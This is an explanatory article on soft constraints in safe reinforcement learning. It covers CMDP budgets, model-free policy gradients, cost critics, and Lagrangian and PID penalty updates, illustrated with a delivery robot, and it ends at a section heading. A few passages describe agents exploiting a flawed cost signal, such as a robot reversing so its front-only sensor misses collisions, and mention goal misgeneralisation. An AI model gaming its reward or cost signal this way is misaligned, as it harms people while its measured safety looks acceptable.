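# Soft constraints in safe reinforcement learning: why they need no dynamics model and when they fit

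## What is a soft constraint in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trying actions, receiving a numerical score, and shifting towards behaviour that scored well. Safe reinforcement learning adds a requirement about what the agent should avoid. A soft constraint puts this requirement in the learning objective, so unsafe behaviour counts against the agent, but the agent can still behave unsafely. A hard constraint must hold at every step, and the methods that enforce one check or restrict each action before the agent carries it out. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed methods for enforcing hard constraints and noted that most research in the field treats safety as a soft constraint.

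### A robot that can drive fast or slowly

Suppose a small delivery robot carries parcels through the corridors of an office building. Its state at each moment consists of its position, its speed, and what its sensors detect about people and furniture nearby. In each state it takes an action, in this case driving fast or driving slowly. It then receives a reward, such as a few points for delivering a parcel, minus a little for every second on the way. One trip from the post room to a desk is an episode. The rule that picks an action in each state is the policy, now usually a neural network. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to probabilities over actions, so the robot may drive fast seven times in ten in the same state. Training adjusts the policy to make the average reward per episode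 as high as possible.

The robot has to drive fast past open doors to learn what happens when it does. Trying out actions like this is called exploration, and it is where the safety problem starts. When OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments for testing safe agents, it gave the example of a factory arm that might flail at random at the start of training and hit the people working beside it.

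### Cost, budget and the constrained decision problem

The simplest way to discourage bumps is to subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for each one. OpenAI illustrates the drawback with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the pay per trip is high enough, the car earns the most by driving recklessly, even after paying for its collisions.

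A fixed fine can be an awkward way to limit bumps. Suppose that driving fast throughout earns the delivery robot 10 points per run and causes 0.5 bumps on average, while driving slowly earns 6 points and causes 0.1. With a fine of f points per bump, fast driving nets 10 − 0.5f and slow driving 6 − 0.1f, and the two are equal at f = 10. Fast driving is the better choice on every run if the fine is smaller than that, and slow driving is if the fine is larger. A designer who would accept 0.3 bumps per run therefore gets either 0.5, which is too many, or 0.1, with the robot driving more slowly than it needed to. The designer also can't work out where the better choice switches without knowing beforehand how often each style of driving causes a bump.

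Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper behind Safety Gym, describe the general difficulty: no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training starts. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too severe a one may produce an agent that learns nothing at all. They recommend keeping safety out of the reward. The environment returns a second number at each step, the cost signal, for instance 1 when the robot touches something and 0 otherwise. The designer then names a budget d, the largest expected total cost per episode that is acceptable, and the problem becomes

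maximise E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost, the sums run over the steps of an episode, and E is the average over everything that varies from one episode to the next. A problem of this shape is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Eitan Altman set out its theory in 1999, and Ray and colleagues call it the de facto standard for constrained reinforcement learning.

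With d = 0.3, the best mixture of the two driving styles is to drive fast on half of the runs, which earns 8 points at exactly 0.3 bumps. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random for this kind of reason, since a mixture can land on the bound where no fixed choice of actions does. (A cleverer robot would drive fast in empty corridors and slowly near doors, and that is what one hopes training will find.)

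A CMDP's definition also includes the probabilities of moving from one state to another, but the agent need not know them. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) assume these probabilities are unknown and estimate average reward and cost from sampled runs. Many papers also discount costs by multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a bump at step 100 counts as about 0.37 of a bump, so a discounted budget does not limit the raw number of violations.

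### Three levels of safety

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, place the budget on the lowest of three levels of safety. They start from a constraint function c(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) of the state x, the action u and the random disturbance w at step k. The function is zero or negative while the system keeps within its limits. For the delivery robot, c could be half a metre minus the distance to the nearest person. At two metres' distance c is −1.5; at twenty centimetres it is +0.3, and the robot is in violation. A hard constraint requires

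c(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0 for every step k

A probabilistic constraint requires the same thing with a stated probability p:

Pr( c(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ p for every step k

A probabilistic constraint must hold with at least probability p at each step. Brunke and colleagues treat it as identical to a hard constraint when p = 1. When p is below 1, the constraint is weaker than it looks, because p applies to each step separately. For example, if p is 0.99, an episode has 100 steps and violations are independent, the robot may finish only about 37 per cent of its runs without a violation. Mestres and colleagues use a version that requires the system to stay within a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

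On the soft level the system merely encourages the constraint, and Brunke and colleagues give two ways to write that down. One relaxes the limit by a slack ε, which is never negative, and charges for it:

c(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ ε, with a penalty l(ε) added to the objective

The penalty is zero only when the slack is zero. The robot may come closer than half a metre to a person, and it pays for doing so. The alternative bounds the expected total,

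E[ Σₖ c(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ] ≤ d

which is the budget of the CMDP. There is a trap in combining this sum with a function that can go negative, since a run with generous clearance most of the way would build up credit that cancels out a collision. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, avoid it by keeping two functions apart: a violation function h that can take either sign, and a cost c = max(h, 0) that never drops below zero.

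Real systems combine different levels of constraint. Limits on what the motors can deliver are typically hard, as Brunke and colleagues note, while limits on the robot's position can be soft. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a continuum between hard and soft constraints that includes hybrids. One type of hybrid controller enforces the constraint strictly whenever a feasible action exists and falls back on a penalty otherwise.

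### What the word "soft" covers

A typical soft-constraint method allows violations up to a set limit, penalizes them, applies the limit only to the average over many episodes, and enforces it only after training is over. These four concessions are separate, so a method can drop one and keep the others.

Whether the designer tolerates violations depends on the number d. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on learning with a zero budget, points out that d = 0 expresses the requirement "never unsafe" exactly, provided that costs are never negative. The average of such costs can only be zero if practically every run has zero cost. A CMDP can therefore state a hard requirement. Even with d = 0, the method may still be soft, because the agent remains free to try any action while it learns and zero is only a target. Zero is also a difficult target. Zheng and colleagues note that approximation errors keep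 a learned estimate of future cost from settling at exactly zero, and Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that so strict a bound may harm the reward. For example, a robot that stays parked would meet a zero budget without doing any of its task.

*SB-TRPO* argues that a positive budget encodes an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk. The amount of violation an agent needs to make progress varies greatly between tasks, so engineers end up tuning the budget until training works, when it should be part of the safety specification. This objection seems right, but it is weaker when the designer has a real limit in mind, such as the number of scuffed skirting boards a building's owner will tolerate.

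A fixed penalty has no budget, so it sets no limit. The same is true of a slack penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. Methods that solve a CMDP with a penalty adjust its weight to meet the budget d, raising it while the agent exceeds d and lowering it when the agent is below d.

Averaging is a different matter again, because it leaves open how the violations fall. At d = 0.3, a hundred runs may contain thirty bumps, and these can be thirty runs with one bump each or a single disastrous run with thirty. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and show how far an average can stand in for a probability. For an undiscounted count of steps in violation,

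Pr( at least one violation in the episode ) ≤ E[ number of steps in violation ]

A budget of 0.3 therefore ensures that at most 30 per cent of runs contain a bump. The converse does not hold. Suppose a robot completes 99 of 100 runs cleanly but scrapes along a door for 50 steps in the other. Only 1 per cent of its runs contain a violation, yet its average cost is 0.5, which exceeds the budget. A designer who wanted at most 1 per cent of runs to contain a violation could set d = 0.01, but this would rule out the robot even though it meets that requirement. Mestres and colleagues also conclude that a suitable expected-cost constraint can imply a probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent.

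### Safety in training and safety in use

A constraint can be soft in the sense that it limits violations only after training. Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by when they have to satisfy the constraint. Some aim for the required level of safety after convergence, when the policy has settled, and only encourage it before then. Others guarantee it during training as well. Among the online algorithms (those that learn while acting) in their table for the expected-cost constraint, only DOPE has a guarantee that covers training. The table also shows that when a constraint applies is independent of whether it limits the average cost or the cost of each run. DOPE keeps the average cost within the budget while it learns. Sauté RL aims to keep the total cost of every run within the budget, with probability 1, but its guarantee begins only after convergence.

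Researchers need to measure safety during training separately from the safety of the final policy. Ray and colleagues record both the final policy's cost and the average cost over training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that benchmark studies have often compared only the final policy's reward and cost. Under that comparison, two delivery robots that both end up at 0.3 bumps per run are equally safe, even if one hit things 500 times during training and the other 20,000 times.

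How much the difference matters depends on where the agent trains. In a simulator the 20,000 bumps harm nobody. Ray and colleagues credit simulators with most of reinforcement learning's successes so far, but expect a shift towards real-world training for problems that are too complex to simulate well. In offline reinforcement learning the agent learns from recorded data and does not act until training ends, so only the final policy needs a safety guarantee, as Zheng and colleagues point out. A robot that learns in real corridors, however, can do damage during training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) mentions collisions and damaged equipment among the possible results, and notes that the danger arises particularly when the agent explores new states and actions.

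### The claim of Krasowski and colleagues

Krasowski and colleagues describe methods with soft constraints as letting the agent explore all actions and states, regardless of safety. The agent can therefore act unsafely during training, especially at the beginning. After enough training it usually learns a safer policy, but without any formal guarantee. They consider the main advantage over probabilistic and hard methods to be that the designer needs no explicit model of the agent's dynamics or of the environment, because the agent learns about safety through experience. They conclude that such methods have "a high potential in non-critical settings", where unsafe actions do no major damage.

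Krasowski and colleagues say that soft-constraint methods work without an explicit dynamics model and "thus" suit settings where little can go wrong. We can check the first part by looking at an algorithm's inputs, while the second is a judgement about risk, which depends on how many violations occur and what each one does. But the second part doesn't follow from the first, because working without a model would be just as useful in high-risk settings. The methods are confined to low-risk settings because they violate constraints during training and don't guarantee that the constraints will hold afterwards.

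The 2025 review of Lyapunov and barrier functions gives somewhat different criteria. It recommends soft safety for exploration in simulation, for constraints that express preferences rather than physical limits, and for violations the system can recover from, such as a slight overshoot in speed. By these criteria, a robot intended for a critical setting could still learn from soft constraints, as long as it did so in simulation. For operation, the review advises adding a filter that enforces the hard constraint.

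Krasowski and colleagues offer no fully satisfactory option for safety-critical tasks that lack a conformant model, which is a simplified dynamics model whose predicted range of outcomes contains everything the real system can do. Hard guarantees require such a model, and without one, they write, only methods without provable safety remain. The delivery robot would face this problem in a hospital ward among frail patients whose movements nobody can bound with confidence. By the researchers' standard, the ward is too critical for soft constraints, but hard constraints are impossible without the model. A probabilistic method could build its model from sampled data, but it would sometimes let an unsafe action through.

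## How can an agent learn safety without a model of the dynamics?

The delivery robot has no model of the people in the building, so it does not know how often anyone steps through a given door. Its chance of bumping into someone depends on this. It can still calculate which way to change its policy, using only a record of its own choices and what followed them. Researchers call such methods model-free.

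### The transition terms vanish

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy, such as the weights of its neural network, and let π(a | s; θ) be the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. A trajectory τ is the full record of one episode: the first state s₀, the first action a₀, the next state s₁, and so on. Its probability is a product,

p(τ; θ) = ρ(s₀) × Πₜ [ π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

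where ρ(s₀) is the probability of starting in s₀ and P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the probability of moving to the next state. The P terms are the dynamics. For the robot they cover its motors, the grip of the floor, and everyone who might walk into the corridor.

The expected reward J_R(θ) adds up the total reward R(τ) of every possible trajectory, weighted by that trajectory's probability. To improve the policy, the algorithm needs the gradient ∇J_R, which gives the direction in which to change θ so that expected reward rises fastest. Differentiating the product directly would leave a formula full of P terms that nobody can fill in. The way around this is an identity from calculus, ∇p = p ∇ log p, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) credits to a 1992 paper by Williams. With it the gradient becomes an average over episodes:

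∇J_R(θ) = Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ; θ) = Σ p(τ; θ) R(τ) ∇ log p(τ; θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇ log p(τ; θ) ]

The logarithm also turns the product into a sum:

log p(τ; θ) = log ρ(s₀) + Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Only the middle term contains θ. New weights in the robot's network change how often it drives fast past a door. They do not change the odds that someone steps out when the robot passes that door at that speed. The first and last terms therefore have a gradient of zero, which leaves

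∇J_R(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

*Policy Gradient with Second Order Momentum* (2025) gives the same proof and concludes that episodes run with the current policy are enough to make the estimate without knowing the dynamics.

The dynamics still affect the result because they determine how often each trajectory appears in the sample. If people use one door constantly, more of the recorded runs past it will end in a bump. The robot doesn't need a formula for P because every move it makes in the building gives it a new draw from P.

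The derivation never used the fact that R is a reward. It works for any number that depends only on what happened in the episode, so the total cost C(τ) can take its place:

∇J_C(θ) = E[ C(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

The cost need not be smooth, and the agent does not need a formula for it. A bump sensor that returns 1 or 0 is enough. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimisation, includes a working version of the reward calculation in 128 lines of code. In that program, the environment is a function that takes an action and returns the next observation, a reward, and a flag for the end of the episode. A safe agent also needs the function to return the cost.

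### A gradient from a thousand runs

To illustrate the formulas with invented numbers, suppose the robot now chooses one speed at the start of each episode and keeps to it. Driving fast earns a reward of 1.0 and causes a collision with probability 0.02. Driving slowly earns 0.6 and causes a collision with probability 0.001. The designer allows d = 0.01 collisions per episode, or ten in a thousand episodes. The robot does not know either probability.

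The policy has a single parameter θ, which sets the probability of driving fast, q = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). For this policy ∇ log π equals 1 − q after a fast run and −q after a slow one. Suppose the robot currently drives fast seven times in ten, which makes these values 0.3 and −0.7. A batch of 1,000 runs then contains about 700 fast runs and 300 slow ones, and the estimated gradient of the reward is

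(700 × 1.0 × 0.3 − 300 × 0.6 × 0.7) / 1,000 = 0.084

The fast runs contain about 14 collisions and the slow runs about 0.3, so the estimated gradient of the cost is

(14 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7) / 1,000 ≈ 0.004

Both numbers are positive, so driving fast more often would raise the reward and the number of collisions. The two calculations use only rewards, counts, and the robot's own action probabilities.

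The cost estimate is far noisier than the reward estimate. The slow runs average 0.3 collisions per batch, so about three batches in four will have none among those runs, while the count among the fast runs will typically fall between 10 and 18. If the robot drove slowly all the time, 37 per cent of its batches would have no collisions. An agent needs more episodes to tell which of its actions caused a harm when that harm is rarer.

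Longer episodes add another kind of noise, because the formula multiplies every action by the total for the whole episode. A bump at step 3 then counts against a harmless turn at step 40. OpenAI shows that an algorithm can weight each action only by what came after it and still get the correct gradient on average, with fewer sample episodes. The algorithm can also subtract a baseline, which can be any quantity that depends only on the state and is usually the expected total from that state onwards. The expected cost next to a busy doorway is high at any speed, and subtracting it leaves the part due to driving fast.

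### The cost critic

To subtract expected cost, the algorithm must first estimate it. This is the job of the cost critic, usually a second neural network, which estimates the total future cost Q_C(s, a) from state s after action a. The quantity obeys a simple relation. The future cost from here is the cost of this step plus the future cost from wherever the agent lands:

Q_C(s, a) = E[ c(s, a) + γ Q_C(s′, a′) ]

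Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy picks there, and γ is the discount factor. The average runs over possible next states, so it depends on P. But the agent does not have to compute that average. After each step it holds one sampled transition (s, a, c, s′), forms the target

y = c + γ Q_C(s′, a′)

and moves its estimate of Q_C(s, a) a little way towards y. This is temporal-difference learning, the same procedure that reinforcement learning uses for rewards.

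Suppose one in fifty fast passes by a certain door ends in a bump, and no further cost follows. The target is then 1 for about one such transition in fifty and 0 for the rest, so the estimate settles near 0.02. This estimate also affects earlier steps. Turning into the corridor with that door has no cost itself, but it leads to a state with an estimate of 0.02, so with γ = 0.99 the target for the turn is 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198. The robot can therefore learn to take a different corridor without bumping into anyone at the corner.

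The algorithm can instead fit the critic to whole episodes, which OpenAI describes as the simplest and the usual way to train a value network. It adds up what the agent received after each state and trains the network to predict that total by minimising the squared error. This avoids basing one estimate on another, but the totals vary more from run to run.

A cost critic could be called a kind of model, since it holds information about the environment, but it isn't the explicit model that Krasowski and colleagues say soft methods can do without. The critic predicts only how much cost will follow if the agent continues with its current policy. It can't predict where the robot will be in two seconds, so no program can use it to search possible futures for a safe one. It also contains no information about harm that has never occurred. Until some sampled transition has a positive cost, every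 target is built from zeros and the network's arbitrary starting values.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses separate critics for reward and cost. Earlier work trained one critic on reward and penalty combined. When the penalty weight changes quickly, that critic's estimates are out of date because they still reflect the old weight. With two critics, the algorithm only has to recombine their outputs using the new weight.

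### Turning a budget into a price

The agent has two gradients that point in opposite directions and needs a rule for weighing them. A fixed penalty supplies a constant weight. In the example, with a penalty of λ per collision, fast driving has a net return of 1 − 0.02λ and slow driving has 0.6 − 0.001λ, so the two have equal returns at λ = 0.4/0.019, or about 21.05. The two gradients above also cancel at this weight.

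A penalty that was once correct can become wrong when the rewards change. Stooke and colleagues point out that if all rewards grow by some factor, the correct penalty grows by the same factor. If the building manager doubles the points for deliveries, the break-even penalty rises to 42.1. A fixed penalty of 30, which used to keep the robot slow, is now too low, and the robot can drive fast on every run. Ray and colleagues add that a constant trade-off that eventually produces a safe policy doesn't account for safety during training.

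The Lagrangian method makes the weight adjustable. It combines the reward with the excess of cost over budget in one expression,

L(θ, λ) = J_R(θ) − λ ( J_C(θ) − d ), with λ ≥ 0

and looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible when λ is set to make it as small as possible. To see why this gives back the original problem, fix a policy and let λ vary. If the policy exceeds its budget, the bracket is positive, and raising λ pushes L down without limit. If the policy is under budget, the smallest value of L comes at λ = 0, where L is just the expected reward. So the best policy in this worst case is the one with the highest reward among those that keep within the budget.

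Algorithms usually work in the reverse order, fixing λ first. The term λd is then a constant and drops out, leaving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc, as Kushwaha and colleagues show. They describe λ as the price of violating the constraint. The right λ minimizes g(λ), the value of L under the best policy for that λ. The slope of g is d minus that policy's cost, so as λ increases, g falls while the cost is above d and rises once it is below d.

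For the robot, g(λ) is the larger of 1 − 0.01λ (always fast) and 0.6 + 0.009λ (always slow). The two lines cross at λ ≈ 21.05, where g is 0.789. Solving the constrained problem directly gives the same value. A robot that drives fast on a share q of its runs has 0.001 + 0.019q collisions per run, which reaches the budget of 0.01 at q = 9/19, or 47.4 per cent. Its average reward is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.474 = 0.789. This agreement is called strong duality, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that it holds for a CMDP under certain conditions.

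The learning algorithm alternates between two updates:

θ ← θ + η ( ∇J_R − λ ∇J_C )

λ ← max( 0, λ + K_I ( J_C − d ) )

The first update moves the policy, with step size η, towards higher reward minus cost weighted by the current Lagrange multiplier. The second raises the multiplier at rate K_I while measured cost exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise. Neither update contains a transition probability. The second needs only the average cost per episode over the latest batch.

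Ray and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline. It adds these updates to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update. In their tests, the Lagrangian versions of PPO and the related algorithm TRPO did better than Constrained Policy Optimization, which recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update. Stooke and colleagues also divide the combined gradient by 1 + λ. Without that division, a λ of 21 would make the policy's steps about twenty times larger than at the start and could destabilise learning.

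### The price rises, batch by batch

The robot starts learning with λ at 0. It drives in batches of 1,000 runs. After each batch, it subtracts 0.01 from the collision rate, multiplies the result by 100, and adds that to λ. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the robot always finds the better speed for the current λ and that collisions occur at exactly their expected rates. A fast batch then has 20 collisions and raises λ by 1, while a slow batch has one collision and lowers λ by 0.9.

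| Batch | λ during the batch | Speed | Collisions | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | fast | 20 | 2 |
| 21 | 20 | fast | 20 | 21 |
| 22 | 21 | fast | 20 | 22 |
| 23 | 22 | slow | 1 | 21.1 |
| 24 | 21.1 | slow | 1 | 20.2 |
| 25 | 20.2 | fast | 20 | 21.2 |
| 26 | 21.2 | slow | 1 | 20.3 |

The robot drives fast for 22 batches and has about 440 collisions before the penalty per collision passes 21.05. The limit would have allowed 220 collisions over the same number of runs. Throughout, the learner receives only rewards and collision counts.

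After batch 22 the robot switches between driving fast and driving slowly, in a pattern that repeats every 19 batches. Nine of those batches are fast, so the robot drives fast 47.4 per cent of the time and averages exactly 0.01 collisions per run. This is the best mixture, but the method achieves it only on average across batches. Each batch has either 20 collisions or one, so none comes near the budget. A designer who stops training and installs the latest policy gets a robot that either collides twice as often as allowed or is slower than it needs to be. Keeping several recent policies and picking one at random for each run would solve this.

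The switching happens because, for a fixed penalty weight λ, the robot's net reward is linear in the share of fast runs. The best answer is therefore all fast or all slow, except at the break-even λ, where every mix gives the same net reward. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the corresponding effect for λ. For a fixed policy, L is linear in λ, so its exact minimum is at zero if the policy is under budget and at the largest permitted λ if it is over. Updating λ in small steps avoids that jump, but Yu and colleagues note that λ and the policy can still drive each other into oscillation.

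An entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of action random, turns the robot's straight line into a curve. With a weight of 0.1 on the bonus, the best share of fast runs falls smoothly as λ rises. λ then settles at about 21.6, and the robot drives fast on 47.4 per cent of its runs. The bonus doesn't prevent the early collisions, because λ still has to climb from zero.

A larger step size would raise λ faster. If the robot adds 1,000 times the excess, λ passes 21.05 after three batches and 60 collisions. If it adds 50 times the excess, this takes 43 batches and 860 collisions. But larger steps also amplify chance. Five extra collisions in a batch, well within normal variation, move λ by 0.5 at the original step size and by 5 at a step size of 1,000. Small steps also have theoretical support, because proofs that the Lagrangian method converges have relied on λ changing more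 slowly than the policy, as Stooke and colleagues observe. An agent that meets this condition may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

### Overshoot and the PID correction

A neural network policy changes gradually, so it doesn't jump between two speeds as the robot does, but its cost can still oscillate because λ lags behind it. λ rises for as long as cost exceeds the budget, so it peaks just as cost comes back down to the budget. Because λ is then too high, cost keeps falling and the agent gives up reward it could have kept. λ comes down only gradually until cost exceeds the budget again. Stooke and colleagues plotted this pattern for a simulated four-legged robot, where λ peaked a quarter of a cycle after cost did. They saw oscillation, or an overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym environments.

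Control engineers know this behaviour. The usual λ update adds up past errors, and a controller that responds only to such a sum is an integral controller. When it is badly tuned, it swings in this way. For a simplified problem with parameters x and excess cost g(x), Stooke and colleagues start from an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988, in which the parameters follow

ẍ + A ẋ + α g(x) ∇g(x) = 0

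This resembles the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the system back towards the constraint, with a strength α that depends on how fast λ moves, and the matrix A acts as friction. With too little friction, the system overshoots. When λ also responds to the current size of the excess, with strength β, the friction becomes A + β ∇g ∇gᵀ. The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can increase the friction but never reduce it.

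The full method is named PID after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. After each batch it computes

Δ = J_C − d

I ← max( 0, I + Δ )

∂ = max( 0, J_C − previous J_C )

λ = max( 0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂ )

The proportional term K_P Δ responds immediately to the current excess cost and vanishes when the excess does. The integral term K_I I is the old update. It is still needed because the other two terms are zero when cost holds steady at the budget, where λ must still have the right value. The derivative term K_D ∂ raises λ when cost is increasing, even if cost is still under budget. It is zero when cost is falling, so it adds no penalty for an agent that is becoming safer.

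None of this requires a dynamics model. The controller regulates the learning process, and Stooke and colleagues treat how a policy update responds to λ as an unknown function. The controller uses only the measured cost. In their experiments, a batch usually contained the ends of only a few episodes, so this measurement was noisy, and they smoothed the proportional and derivative terms over successive batches.

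If the delivery robot keeps K_I = 100 and uses K_P = 1,000, the proportional term keeps λ 10 higher during fast driving, starting with the first batch. λ then passes 21.05 after 12 batches and 240 collisions, compared with 22 batches and 440 collisions without the proportional term. The robot still switches between speeds, though. After one slow batch the proportional term turns negative, λ drops from 22 to 2.1, and the robot speeds up again. Damping helps a policy that can adjust gradually, which this robot can't do because it has only two speeds.

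### Does the correction work?

Stooke and colleagues trained simulated robots in Safety Gym, from a point that moves about an arena to a four-legged machine with twelve joints, and measured how far each successive policy exceeded the budget, summed over training. Adding the proportional term reduced this total in all four environments, across a wide range of values for K_I. A very fast integral update (K_I = 0.1) also removed the oscillation but lowered reward, apparently because it made the penalty weight swing between extremes. Adding the derivative term prevented overshoot that remained with the proportional and integral terms alone.

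*Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID method and an ordinary Lagrangian method built on TRPO, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, average cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 with the ordinary method. An agent with no safety constraint averaged 19.9, so neither method had much effect. PID did worse in its worst episodes, though, with a 99th percentile cost of 83 against 64. The paper proposes a rival method, and its result may depend on the controller settings used, but it suggests that the gains in the original experiments don't carry over automatically.

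The benchmark *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader comparison, with eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. A trained policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25.

| Method | Safe at level 1 | Safe at level 2 | Safe at level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 25% | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 88% | 38% | 25% | 50% |
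| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| PPO with PID | 100% | 50% | 88% | 79% |

The fixed penalty does as well as PPO-Lagrangian on the easiest tasks but far worse as the number of hazards grows, as one would expect of a penalty that cannot adjust. PPO-Lagrangian was safer than the PID version, at least in the final policies, which is the opposite of what Stooke and colleagues found. However, PPO-Lagrangian earned low rewards, and Tomilin and colleagues describe the PID version as trading some safety for slightly better performance. Part of the shortfall in reward was unrelated to safety, since tightening PPO's own limit on policy changes raised both methods' rewards on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

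They also found that cost stayed close to the limit under most settings of either method, so tuning may matter less than the early work implied. It seems to matter more with several constraints. *LOCU* (2026) tried a range of PID settings on a task with multiple constraints, each with its own penalty weight, and only a narrow range kept costs steadily near their limits. The paper attributes this to all the weights acting on the same policy, so that a correction for one constraint disturbs the others.

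More recent proposals change how the penalty multiplier λ is set. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates the overall disturbance to the cost and compensates for it. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this method. Yu and colleagues calculate λ from scratch for each batch of trajectories, giving extra weight to those with a high reward after the penalty. Their λ varies smoothly and can rise before average cost reaches the budget. They prove convergence for problems small enough to store the policy in a table, and rely on experiments for neural networks.

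*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to learn a separate penalty weight for each state. For the delivery robot, the penalty weight could then be high beside a busy door and almost zero in an empty corridor. According to the paper, such a network can generalise too broadly and penalise safe places because they are close to dangerous ones.

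None of these rules requires a dynamics model, but each has settings that an engineer must choose. Stooke and colleagues set theirs by hand. Testing each setting takes another training run, which on a physical robot would involve more collisions.

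## What has to be supplied in place of a dynamics model?

The delivery robot used collision counts, a budget and about 22,000 runs to bring its collisions under control. Somebody had to install the bump sensor, choose the budget, and free the robot whenever a collision left it stuck. When Krasowski and colleagues write that soft-constraint methods need no explicit model, they are describing the algorithm's inputs. The designer still has to supply a good deal, some of which contains knowledge that would otherwise go into a dynamics model.

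### A signal that recognises harm

The agent can only learn to avoid what the cost signal registers. In the CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues wrote the costs by hand. Depending on the task, an agent incurs a cost for hitting an obstacle, entering a hazard region, exceeding a speed limit, rising above a set height, touching the ground with the wrong limb, or leaving a permitted area. Somebody had to judge before training that each of these was dangerous. Each cost also requires a measurement that is readily available in a simulator but may not be on a physical machine.

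Designers may define harm by what they can measure. In *SPiDR* (2025), As, Qu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, to follow speed commands. The danger was that its legs would strike each other, which can damage the robot or make it fall. Their cost signal returns 1 whenever a joint enters the outermost quarter of its range. They chose this rule, rather than detecting collisions directly, because the robot measures joint positions reliably. To write it, they already had to know how the robot's mechanics lead to collisions.

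Krasowski and colleagues warn that a hand-written reward can overlook a detail, so that the agent scores well by behaving unsafely. A separate cost signal has the same weakness. Suppose the delivery robot's bump sensor covers only its front. The robot then records no bumps when it reverses past doorways, so as λ rises, the penalty pushes it towards reversing and the collisions the sensor misses.

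Human judgement can replace a hand-written rule, but Krasowski and colleagues consider it error-prone too, because people find it hard to convey constraints that are rare or apply only under certain conditions. They add that even with a correct specification, the policy may fail in states unlike those it trained on, or the agent may learn to act safely while ignoring its task, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

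Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, address the case where the designer can write down neither the cost nor the budget, because that would require anticipating every kind of unsafe behaviour. Their method needs only a label for each recorded run, safe or unsafe. After every step, a network estimates the probability that the run is safe so far, and the step's score is the ratio of the new estimate to the previous one. If the estimates are 0.99, 0.98, 0.49 and 0.49, the scores are 0.99, 0.99, 0.5 and 1, so the method treats the third step as the unsafe one. The logarithms of these scores add up over a run as costs do, so PPO-Lagrangian can use them, with a target of 90 per cent safe runs in place of a budget. The results came close to those of PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs. However, a script labelled the runs using the true rule, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when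 people make labelling mistakes.

Methods that enforce hard constraints also need a definition of harm. Krasowski and colleagues, for example, start from a set of safe states. With soft constraints the definition can be simpler, because the cost signal need only register a collision when it happens, and the agent learns from experience how early to brake. Günster (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Constraints And Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, points out that encoding such foresight in advance is difficult when the system must start evading long before it reaches the limit.

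The budget is easier to supply but just as easy to get wrong. Ray and colleagues set it at 25 for Safety Gym's episodes of 1,000 steps, and Tomilin and colleagues use the same number. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, this allows an agent to be in violation 2.5 per cent of the time. A shared figure helps researchers compare algorithms, but a building's owner can't use it to decide how many bumps to accept.

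### Resets and experience

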